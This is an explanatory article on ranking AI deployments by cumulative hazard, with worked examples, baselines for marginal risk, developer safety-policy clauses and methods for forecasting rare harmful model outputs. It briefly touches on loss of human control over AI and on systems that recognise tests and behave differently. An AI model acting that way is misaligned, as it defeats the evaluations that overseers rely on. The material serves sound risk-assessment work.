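# Ranking AI deployments by risk that accumulates over time

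## What a hazard profile is

A hazard profile is a curve showing the risk of an AI deployment plan over time, plotted either as the risk in each month or as the running total. An organisation can usually deploy an AI system in several ways, and the one it picks may stay in place for years. Two plans can both carry an acceptable risk this month and still differ widely in the chance that something goes badly wrong before the contract ends. Comparing them requires tracking each plan's risk month by month and adding it up.

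The mathematics of hazard profiles was first used by nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers to set profitable premiums, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) statistics handbook. Engineers use it to study the failure of products such as fuel pumps and memory chips. Economists who write about catastrophic risk from AI use the same equations to model the risk of civilisation failing.

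In an invented example, an insurance company wants an AI agent to process claims and worries about a leak of customer records. Under plan A, it buys a mature agent that can read every customer file, and the chance of a leak is 0.4 percent a month for as long as the agent runs. Under plan B, the agent can open only the file it is working on, but the permission system is new and staff will make mistakes setting it up. The chance of a leak is 0.9 percent a month for the first six months and 0.2 percent a month after that. If the company's board accepts anything under 1 percent a month, both plans pass every month. Which plan is safer depends on how long the company intends to keep the agent.

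A and B may well run on the same model, but they are separate deployments. A deployment is one AI system used under stated conditions: who uses it, how much, and with what access and safeguards.

### The hazard rate and its clock

The 0.4 percent in plan A is a hazard rate, or period hazard, which is the chance per unit of time or use that a specified harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it exactly as the probability that an item fails between time t and time t + Δt, given that it has not failed before t, divided by Δt, in the limit as Δt approaches zero. NIST compares this rate to a car's speedometer, where a reading of 45 mph holds for this instant and may change in the next.

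The condition "given that it has not happened yet" changes the denominator. Suppose (invented numbers again) that 1,000 identical devices start work, 100 have failed by the end of month 12, and 9 more fail in month 13. The hazard rate for month 13 is 9 out of 900, or 1 percent, because only 900 devices were still working when the month began.

The insurance company doesn't have a thousand identical deployments to count, so its 0.4 percent has to come from testing, other companies' experience or somebody's judgement. The formulas below give equally precise results whether that figure is a good estimate or a bad guess, so the decimal places in a result are not evidence that it is accurate.

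Exposure is the amount of use over which risk is counted, and it can be measured in queries, agent runs or miles as well as months. NIST's handbook has an example with fuel pumps whose hazard rises as they wear. A typical pump runs 800 hours a year, and about 30 percent of pumps fail within five years, or 4,000 hours. A taxi that ran its pump for twice as many hours a year would face the same 30 percent chance of failure within two and a half years. If each run of an AI agent carries a one-in-a-million chance of a leak (an invented figure), 1,000 runs a month give a hazard of 0.1 percent a month and 10,000 runs give 1 percent. An agent with a lower risk per run can therefore have a higher risk per month if people use it more.

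The horizon is the length of time that a comparison of the deployments covers. In the insurance company's case, the choice of horizon determines how they rank.

### From hazard to probability

Call S(t) the survival probability, meaning the chance that the harm has not happened by time t, and h(t) the hazard rate at that moment. To be unharmed at t + Δt, a deployment has to get as far as t and then come through the next short stretch, which it does with probability 1 − h(t)Δt. So

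S(t + Δt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δt).

Survival therefore shrinks at the proportional rate h(t), which is another way of saying that the logarithm of S falls by h(t)Δt in each short stretch. At the start S is 1 and its logarithm is 0. After many stretches the logarithm equals minus the sum of all the hazard so far. That sum is the cumulative hazard, written H (an integral, where the rate changes continuously). Undoing the logarithm gives S = e^(−H), and the probability P that the harm has happened at least once is the remainder:

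P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of limits on AI development, works the standard case. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because plain addition counts some years twice, namely those in which a first event in March would have had a second one behind it in August. (Multiplying twelve monthly survival chances of 0.99 gives 11.4 percent instead of 11.3. The difference comes from reading "1 percent" as the chance for a whole month or as a continuous rate, and at hazards this small it hardly matters.)

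Adding up the percentages gives roughly the right probability over short horizons but overstates it over long ones. The same 1 percent a month for ten years gives H = 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent, where addition would give 120 percent. Inverting the formula gives H = −ln(1 − P), so a 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39.

All of this also holds when the rate changes. NIST's *Exponential*, the handbook's page on the constant-rate case, notes that any changing rate curve can be approximated by using each month's average as a constant rate for that month. Plan B's rate is then 0.009 for each of the first six months and 0.002 for every month after. The two plans compare as follows.

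| Horizon | H, plan A | H, plan B | Chance of a leak, A | Chance of a leak, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.024 | 0.054 | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| 12 months | 0.048 | 0.066 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 21 months | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 60 months | 0.240 | 0.162 | 21.3% | 15.0% |

On this harm alone, a company should prefer A if it looks one year ahead and B if it looks five years ahead. A ranking reversal occurs when the deployment that counts as safer changes in this way. Here a longer horizon causes the reversal, but a different measure or assumption can also cause one.

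Plan B's profile, high at first and then low and flat, is a familiar shape in engineering. NIST reports that the failure rate of many mechanical and electronic products starts high, drops within weeks or months, stays level for most of the product's life and climbs again as parts wear out. Engineers call this the bathtub curve. The evidence for it comes from hardware, and AI agents have no physical parts to wear out, so the curve doesn't predict how an agent's failure rate will change. But it shows that the failure rate in the first month can be a poor guide to the rate in the fortieth.

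Terms vary between fields. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper on whether faster technological progress endangers civilisation, uses "hazard curve" for the curve of the rate and "cumulative risk" for H, the area under it.

### Which harms the formula fits

The formula needs one specified event that either has or has not happened, such as a leak of records. A lot of damage from AI systems doesn't take this form. Suppose the insurance company's agent also underpays some claims by a few pounds each. Under either plan, the probability of at least one underpaid claim is close to 1 within a week, so P is useless for ranking the plans. The relevant measure is the total underpaid, which can be found by simple addition. Setting a threshold, such as the total at which a regulator steps in, would turn the slow damage into an event, but the hazard in month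 30 would then depend on what built up during the previous 29 months. This dependence is central to research on accumulative AI risk.

The right measure also depends on whether the system is repaired after the event. NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for the first failure of items that nobody repairs. For a system that people fix and restart, the handbook uses the rate of occurrence of failures, which is the slope of the cumulative number of failures averaged over many similar systems. If the insurance company closes each leak and the risk stays at 1 percent a month, it should expect 1.2 leaks in ten years. This figure can exceed 1 because it is an average number of events rather than a probability.

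A terminal harm is one that ends the deployment's benefits for good. It can happen only once, and it takes with it every benefit that later months would have brought. Gan's model concerns an extreme case, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Whether a more ordinary harm is terminal can depend on other people's decisions. The leak is repairable if the company keeps its agent, and terminal for the deployment if a regulator orders the agent switched off. (The customers' records are out either way. A comparison that counts only the company's benefits will miss that.)

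A hazard rate also doesn't measure how bad the harm is, so a nuisance and a disaster can have identical hazard profiles. According to NIST, reliability analysis treats a failure that kills people the same way as a factory tool that drifts slightly out of specification, and the engineer and the customer have to define what counts as a failure. Anyone comparing two deployments has to specify the harm before calculating anything, and account for its severity separately.

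### State hazard and step hazard

So far we have assumed that the AI system stays the same throughout the horizon. In practice its owner will replace it with a more capable one, perhaps several times, and each replacement can itself be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished this danger from the kind that builds up over time in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* notes some earlier mentions of the distinction.

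State hazard comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, if nobody can deflect an asteroid, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than by 2029. Step hazard comes from moving to a new condition. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives the example of creating the first superintelligent AI, where the risk jumps during or just after the event instead of building up year after year.

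Gan turns both into quantities that can go into H. State hazard accrues per month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard accrues per unit of capability gained. The insurance company's agent therefore adds state hazard in every month of service, and each move to a stronger model adds step hazard according to the size of the advance. Six large upgrades and twelve small ones that end at the same capability add the same step hazard, so skipping versions does not reduce it.

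State hazard and step hazard respond differently to delay. In Gan's scenario, which takes its main numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI development runs at full speed for 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The cumulative hazard is ln 4, or 1.39, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. If development takes twice as long at every level of capability, and safety research achieves nothing with the extra time, state hazard doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 while step hazard stays at 0.69. The total rises to 2.08, and the probability of catastrophe to 87.5 percent.

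That supposition is the weak point, since time for safety research is the main reason anyone wants to slow down. In Gan's equations, safety knowledge scales down both kinds of hazard at every later level. With the values in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), one year of safety research at the usual effort multiplies later hazards by about 0.36. That figure makes delay look very attractive, but it comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says plainly that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes whether delay helps or hurts as a question about the hazard functions and the productivity of safety research, "not about preferences".

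The claim that speed leaves step hazard unchanged is also an assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare it to Russian roulette, where each new technology is one pull of the trigger and pulling faster does not change the odds over a fixed number of pulls. The claim holds only if the risk of one experiment does not depend on how many others are running at the same time. That may not be true when a company replaces its model and its permission system in the same week.

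### The order of the work

To rank its AI deployments, the insurance company first names the harm and the unit of exposure. It also decides whether to count all of the risk or only the marginal risk, which is the part a deployment adds to a stated baseline, such as clerks handling the claims by hand. For each deployment, it then estimates the hazard per period, adds this up over the periods to the horizon, and weighs the total against what the agent earns or saves over the same time.

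The next step is to test the assumptions behind the ranking. Attackers may respond to the agent, and its hazard may change as people use it. The sums may also be unbounded if a loss, a benefit or the horizon is unbounded. Even in the simple invented case, plan B's advantage at five years depends on a rate of 0.2 percent a month holding for 54 months, and nobody will have observed any of those months when the company signs.

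## Cumulative and incremental measures of risk

"Incremental risk" can mean the risk that a deployment adds to a baseline, or marginal risk. It can also mean the risk in a single period, such as a month, rather than over all periods up to the horizon. The two distinctions are independent, so the insurance company can ask about total or added risk over either one month or five years.

Suppose the clerks who handle claims today also leak customer records, at a rate of 0.3 percent a month (another invented figure). Plan A, the mature agent that can read every file, has a hazard of 0.4 percent a month.

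| | Plan A | Clerks | Added by plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak in one month | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Chance of a leak in 60 months | 21.3% | 16.5% | about 5 points |

A vendor would probably quote the 0.1, while a customer whose records are in the files has more reason to care about the 21.3. Both figures are correct. (The extra 0.1 percent a month would by itself cause a leak within five years with probability 1 − e^(−0.06), or 5.8 percent. The added risk is a little lower because in some of those cases the clerks would have leaked the records anyway.)

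Under plan B, the agent with the new permission system, the hazard starts 0.6 points above the clerks' rate and after six months settles 0.1 points below it. Judged on its first month, B is the worst of the three options. By month 42 its cumulative risk equals the clerks', and over five years a leak is less likely under B than with the clerks.

If two deployments share a baseline, subtracting it from both leaves their order unchanged, so the company can rank A against B without choosing a baseline. The baseline matters when the company decides whether to buy either agent, and when people judge deployments against different baselines. Suppose agent X has a hazard of 0.50 percent a month and replaced a version at 0.48 percent, while agent Y has a hazard of 0.20 percent and replaced a version at 0.10 percent. X added 0.02 percentage points and Y added 0.10, so X ranks as safer when each agent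 is compared with its predecessor, even though X's hazard is two and a half times Y's.

### Baselines in use

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes four baselines for judging advanced AI models.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People working without AI | What changes when AI does the task | How much risk people already create |
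| The world at an earlier date, such as 2023 | Everything AI has added since then | Which developer or release added it |
| The developer's previous model | What this upgrade changes | Everything earlier upgrades added |
| A competitor's model | What one more such model changes | The risk from all such models together |

A baseline set at the world of 2023 stays fixed, while one set at the previous model or a competitor's model changes with every release. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, draw a similar distinction between a "pre-AI" baseline, which contains no modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' frontier safety policies, which set out how companies will handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models, and found that developers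 were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

The choice of baseline can completely change a verdict about marginal risk. In a hypothetical case, a novice has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous project without AI, 5 percent with the models already on sale, and 5.5 percent with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 4.5 percentage points on a pre-AI baseline and 0.5 on a post-AI baseline. Readers learn very little from a company's report of "low marginal risk" unless it names the baseline.

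### The case for marginal risk

Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. The absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and have left little data. A comparison can be useful even when both absolute figures are unreliable. If the insurance company's testers overestimate every leak rate by a factor of two, they will put the agent at 0.8 percent a month and the clerks at 0.6. Both figures and the difference between them will be twice what they should be, but the ratio of four to three will be correct. This advantage disappears if the testers overestimate the clerks' risk and underestimate the agent's.

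*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, takes this reasoning further with a method for cases where nobody can say what the right answer was. For instance, nobody knows how a defendant held in jail would have behaved on bail, and an approved supplier's faults may take years to appear.

Chen and colleagues apply it to an organisation that has two people score each application from 1 to 5 and calls in a third if the scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model, but it has no record of which past scores were correct. They therefore propose comparing things evaluators can observe, such as whether a system gives an application the same score when it reads it twice, or when somebody rewords it without changing its meaning.

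This requires two generous assumptions. The first is that the existing process is acceptable, though the paper concedes that people often accept a process only because it hasn't yet failed badly or they have no better alternative. The second is that a consistent system is less risky, but a model that undervalued every application from one region by the same amount would look very consistent despite its bias.

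Marginal risk also isolates what a decision changes. If the company decides against the agent, the clerks will keep leaking records at 0.3 percent a month. If the company counted the agent's whole hazard and ignored the clerks' hazard, it could reject an agent that leaks less than the people it would replace.

### How small increases add up

Suppose the insurance company buys plan A and the vendor then releases ten new versions, each raising the hazard by 10 percent over the version before. The board has a rule against increases above 15 percent.

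| Release | Increase over previous version | Increase over original | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.40% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.44% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% | 0.48% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% | 0.64% |
| 9 | 10% | 136% | 0.94% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% | 1.04% |

All ten releases pass, and the hazard ends at 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its starting level. The tenth release pushes the hazard above the 1 percent a month that the board originally thought acceptable, but a rule about increases would not detect this. If the board had compared each release with the original agent, the second release would have failed the same 15 percent rule.

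The drift also raises the cumulative risk. If each version, including the original, stays in service for three months, the chance of at least one leak over the 33 months is 19.9 percent, compared with 12.4 percent if the original agent were used throughout.

A stricter limit per release doesn't solve the problem if releases come more often. Twenty releases that each add 5 percent multiply the hazard by 2.65. The board would have to limit the increase per year, measure from a fixed date, or allow no increase at all. Williams and colleagues mention a principle of the last kind in European transport regulation, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The first release would fail under GAMAB. The drift therefore requires both a moving baseline and a tolerance for small increases,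 which the board renews with each release.

Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may appear safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the total risk from all AI development becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" dynamic. They consider it plausible but offer no measured case of it.

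A written limit on total risk would make such a drift visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on the group of criteria covering risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. The scores reflect what the documents commit to, so a company could have a strict internal limit that it hasn't published, but outsiders couldn't use that limit to detect drift.

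### Competitors as the baseline

Other industries rarely use a competitor as the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they give is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. Those laboratories, however, are strictly regulated.

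Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download, and Amazon considered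 what a model added to public research and tools.

Meta's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this has an odd consequence. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is essential, and both stay below the threshold. (Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.)

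An analogy from liability law shows why marginal risks, measured one at a time with everybody else's conduct taken as given, need not add up to the total. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine. Every mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, and so is their sum, even though the worker has cancer. Some courts would hold all of the companies liable.

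A company can weaken its safeguards without raising total risk only if it is right about its competitor's model and about how the harm occurs. Companies can be unsure even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. A company knows even less about a competitor's model and cannot see some of its safeguards. A company that overestimates a competitor's capabilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards is more likely to weaken its own.

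How the harm comes about matters just as much. The argument works best for deliberate misuse, where a terrorist who already has one capable, unguarded model may gain nothing from another. Even then, Williams and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if the terrorist knows about the unguarded model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are no more useful together than apart. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

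The argument fails for accidents because the harm grows with exposure. If a chatbot gives harmful health advice to some fraction of its users, a second chatbot with equally weak safeguards harms more people. Williams and colleagues suggest that two models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing loss of control over an AI system, could double the probability compared with one model. If the two risks are independent, the combined probability is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. It would be lower if one shared flaw caused both failures, and higher if the systems made each other more dangerous.

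Companies revise these clauses often. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, instead sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic commits to staying in line with these recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

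Under the 2025 clause, a company unsure about its competitors had no grounds to relax its safeguards, but under the 2026 text the same uncertainty means the stricter commitments don't apply. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy describes its predecessor as a promise to reduce absolute risk regardless of what others did. That is slightly oversimplified, because the 2025 clause did take competitors into account.

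The 2026 policy also uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic therefore measures this danger from a fixed date, while its strictest commitments depend on what competitors are doing now.

Anthropic's log of changes says that its new Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a key aim is to be candid even when a model poses absolute risk but adds little marginal risk. The reports make a slow rise in risk easier to see, but they don't cap it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is on balance better than commitments a company won't keep, and that the net effect will depend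 on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

### One period or all periods

Philosophers disagree about period and cumulative risk when considering the survival of humanity, where the time horizon is extremely long. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth at least 10^8 lives in expectation.

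Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that the change isn't tiny. (The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) Bostrom's 10^−8 is a reduction in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. If every century carries the same small extinction risk r, the cumulative hazard over N centuries is about rN. Setting that equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability of surviving all N, gives

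r ≈ −ln(p)/N.

A billion years is 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be about −ln(10^−8)/10^7, or 1.84 × 10^−6. Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10^−6, but this slip doesn't affect the argument. He cites estimates of 15 to 20 percent for the present century, so the "tiny" reduction means cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000 and keeping it that low.

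The same distortion can affect AI deployments whose cumulative risk is close to 100 percent. Under plan A, with a hazard of 0.4 percent a month for five years, lowering the chance of a leak by one percentage point requires a 5 percent cut in the monthly hazard. An agent with a hazard of 10 percent a month for ten years has only an e^(−12) chance of avoiding a leak, about six in a million. Lowering its chance of a leak by one percentage point requires cutting the monthly hazard by more than 60 percent, from 10 percent to 3.8 percent.

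Thorstad also objects that people today can't do much about risk in distant centuries. He shows how this affects cost-effectiveness using an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk to humanity from biological threats by 1 percent. If total extinction risk is 20 percent per century, the programme costs $50 to $200 per year of life saved under the estimate's most favourable model when it lowers biological risk in every future century, and $250 to $1,000 when it does so only in this century. At a constant total risk of r per century, lowering biological risk in one century is worth about r times as much as lowering it in all of them.

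This depends on the risk staying roughly constant. The formula gives an average rate, and very different histories can have the same average. For example, humanity could face a 20 percent risk in each of the next 82 centuries, followed by complete safety, and still have about a 10^−8 chance of lasting a billion years. Many people who want to reduce extinction risk expect a faster version of this, in which the risk is high now but soon falls to a permanently low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, and his paper mostly sets it aside.

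The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. If one gives even 1 percent credence to a model in which the stakes are extremely high, the expected stakes are high, whatever the other models imply. On Bostrom's numbers, if the risk stays at 20 percent per century forever, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 5 × 10^7 lives in expectation. If there is a 1 percent chance that surviving this century would make humanity safe for the rest of the billion years, the same reduction is worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 10^16, or 10^12 lives, about 20,000 times as many.

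In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad answers that naming a strong claim about the far future is not enough to justify giving it a 1 percent probability. The time of perils hypothesis combines several such claims: that risk is now very high, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and will then stay low for a million years or more without exception. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to put the combined probability near 1 percent, or even near 10^−5 or 10^−15. He adds that defenders argue the same way about population size and moral theory, and lose some orders of magnitude each time.

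In a comment on the post, Chappell objects that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as the default and asks only the other side for arguments. Chappell finds it plausible that civilisation will become stable if it survives the next few centuries.

In the example above, the chance of lasting safety doubles the value of the reduction if its probability is about one in two million. At 10^−5 it still dominates the calculation, and at 10^−15 it adds a tenth of one life. The disagreement is thus over a probability that nobody knows how to estimate to within many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's warning about presentation survives either way, since a reduction in cumulative risk can look small and demand a huge change in every period. Whether reducing the risk of one period is worth little depends on a forecast of the later ones, and the formula cannot supply that. (Futures of infinite length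 raise further problems.)

### Which measure suits which decision

| Decision | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| Which of two deployments to choose for a job | Cumulative risk of each over the same horizon |
| Whether to replace the existing process at all | Cumulative risk added to that process, and the total against a fixed limit |
| Whether to install the next version | Increase over the current version, and increase over a baseline with a fixed date |
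| Whether to drop a safeguard that a competitor lacks | Total risk to everyone exposed to either system |
| Where to spend safety effort this year | Hazard in the periods that the effort can affect, with a stated forecast for later ones |

Two of these decisions need a pair of measures, which can conflict. Suppose the clerks' leak rate is 1.2 percent a month, the agent's is 1.1 percent, and the board's limit is 1 percent. The agent exceeds the limit, but keeping the clerks instead would leave customers worse off. The company should then prefer the agent to the clerks and treat the limit as a reason to improve or replace both. The limit should block a deployment outright only if the company has a safer option, which may be to stop doing the task.

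A limit on the monthly hazard can't replace a limit on cumulative risk. The company should also choose its limit and its baseline before it sees any test results, because a board that chooses its baseline afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the new version's added risk look small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that under established risk standards, an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies and analyses the risks.

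## Estimating the hazard of one period

So far the insurance company has assumed monthly leak rates of 0.4 percent for plan A and 0.9 percent falling to 0.2 percent for plan B. It could estimate these rates by testing the agents, working out how a leak would happen, or looking at how similar agents have performed in use. Testing is the obvious place to start, but any affordable test is much smaller than the deployment itself.

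### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers run an agent n times and see no leak. If each run leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, so an agent that handles a million runs a month could still leak 300 times a month. This bound is a worst case. A best guess requires a starting belief about p. If every value of p seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate afterwards is 1/(n + 2), or about 100 leaks a month.

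If plan A's agent processes 10,000 claims a month, a hazard of 0.4 percent a month means a leak rate of 4 in 10 million per claim. To establish that rate with a test that finds no leaks, the company would need 7.5 million runs, more than sixty years' worth of claims.

Upper bounds can also produce a misleading ranking. If one vendor reports 50,000 clean runs and another reports 5,000, their bounds are 0.006 and 0.06 percent per run. The second agent looks ten times as risky, but the only known difference is the size of the test. A cautious buyer may still prefer the first vendor, as long as it understands that the first agent has been tested more but hasn't been shown to be safer.

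All of this assumes that the test runs resemble real use, which is false if the system recognises tests or its behaviour drifts after release.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request nine times and comply on the tenth. Most safety benchmarks give a model each request only once or a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of safety and security risks, using five prompts from each of 18 categories. Each model received every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, the setting that makes responses least random, and an automated judge labelled the 9,000 responses from each model.

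With three responses per prompt, the models' average safety scores ran from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 responses, every model had fewer prompts with a perfect record. This is partly because more attempts give a model more chances to fail, but models also make many attempts in deployment.

The gap between two of the models depended heavily on what counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
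|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Those, plus other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Those, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B does better on all three definitions. Whether the ratio was 2.5 or 11 would matter a lot if there were a third model in the comparison or a price difference to justify. Temperature also affects the failure rate. On the broadest definition, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature zero to about 3 percent at 0.8. In a separate calibration run, Gemma's rose from 5.5 percent at zero to 7.6 percent at 1.0. A company should therefore test an agent at the settings it will use.

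Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, which comes to 5,361 harmful responses from Gemma per 100,000 queries. This holds only if every query is of the kind he tested. To take a made-up figure, if only one query in a thousand were of that kind, the expected number would be about five.

The 9,000 responses also contain less information than 9,000 independent tests would, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. With m responses per prompt and a correlation ρ between them, N responses are worth about

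N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, Broadwater's 9,000 responses would be worth 178. Gemma's 5.4 percent would then have a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all the responses were independent. Broadwater partly deals with this by resampling whole prompts when he calculates the intervals for his temperature comparison. He also finds that estimates settle after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, so beyond that point a tester with money left should buy more prompts.

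### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Repeated sampling works well for failures that occur a few percent of the time. For much rarer failures, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close each test query comes to causing one and extrapolates from the closest queries.

The method starts with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate p by sampling many responses. If they are looking for one specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. A query that the model refuses nearly every time still has a p above zero.

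They then convert p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out the small probabilities. A p of one in a million scores −2.63, 1 percent scores −1.53 and 50 percent scores 0.37.

Now let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at the top end:

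ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. Converting that score back gives the corresponding p.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores run from the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query. Suppose p is one in a million for the one-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 query. Each tenfold step in rarity adds the same amount to the score, which here means multiplying ln p by two-thirds.

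| One query in | Chance that a response fails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Adding up p over all the queries in a month turns this into a period hazard. For a million queries, the line implies about 1.3 expected failures, and so a 73 percent chance of at least one. Nearly two-thirds of the expected failures come from queries between the one-in-1,000 and one-in-100,000 levels, none of which has more than a 1.7 percent chance of failing. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

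If testers had taken one response to each of the 1,000 queries and seen no failure, the rule of three would have let them exclude only rates above 3,000 failures a month. The forecast is much tighter because it assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give one specific harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for much larger sets, and compared the forecasts with the measured results. They also tested a rival method, which fits a bell curve to all of the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in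 orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Failure chance of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set failure chance | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(For the middle row, they measured the probability of a telltale keyword instead of a whole sentence.)

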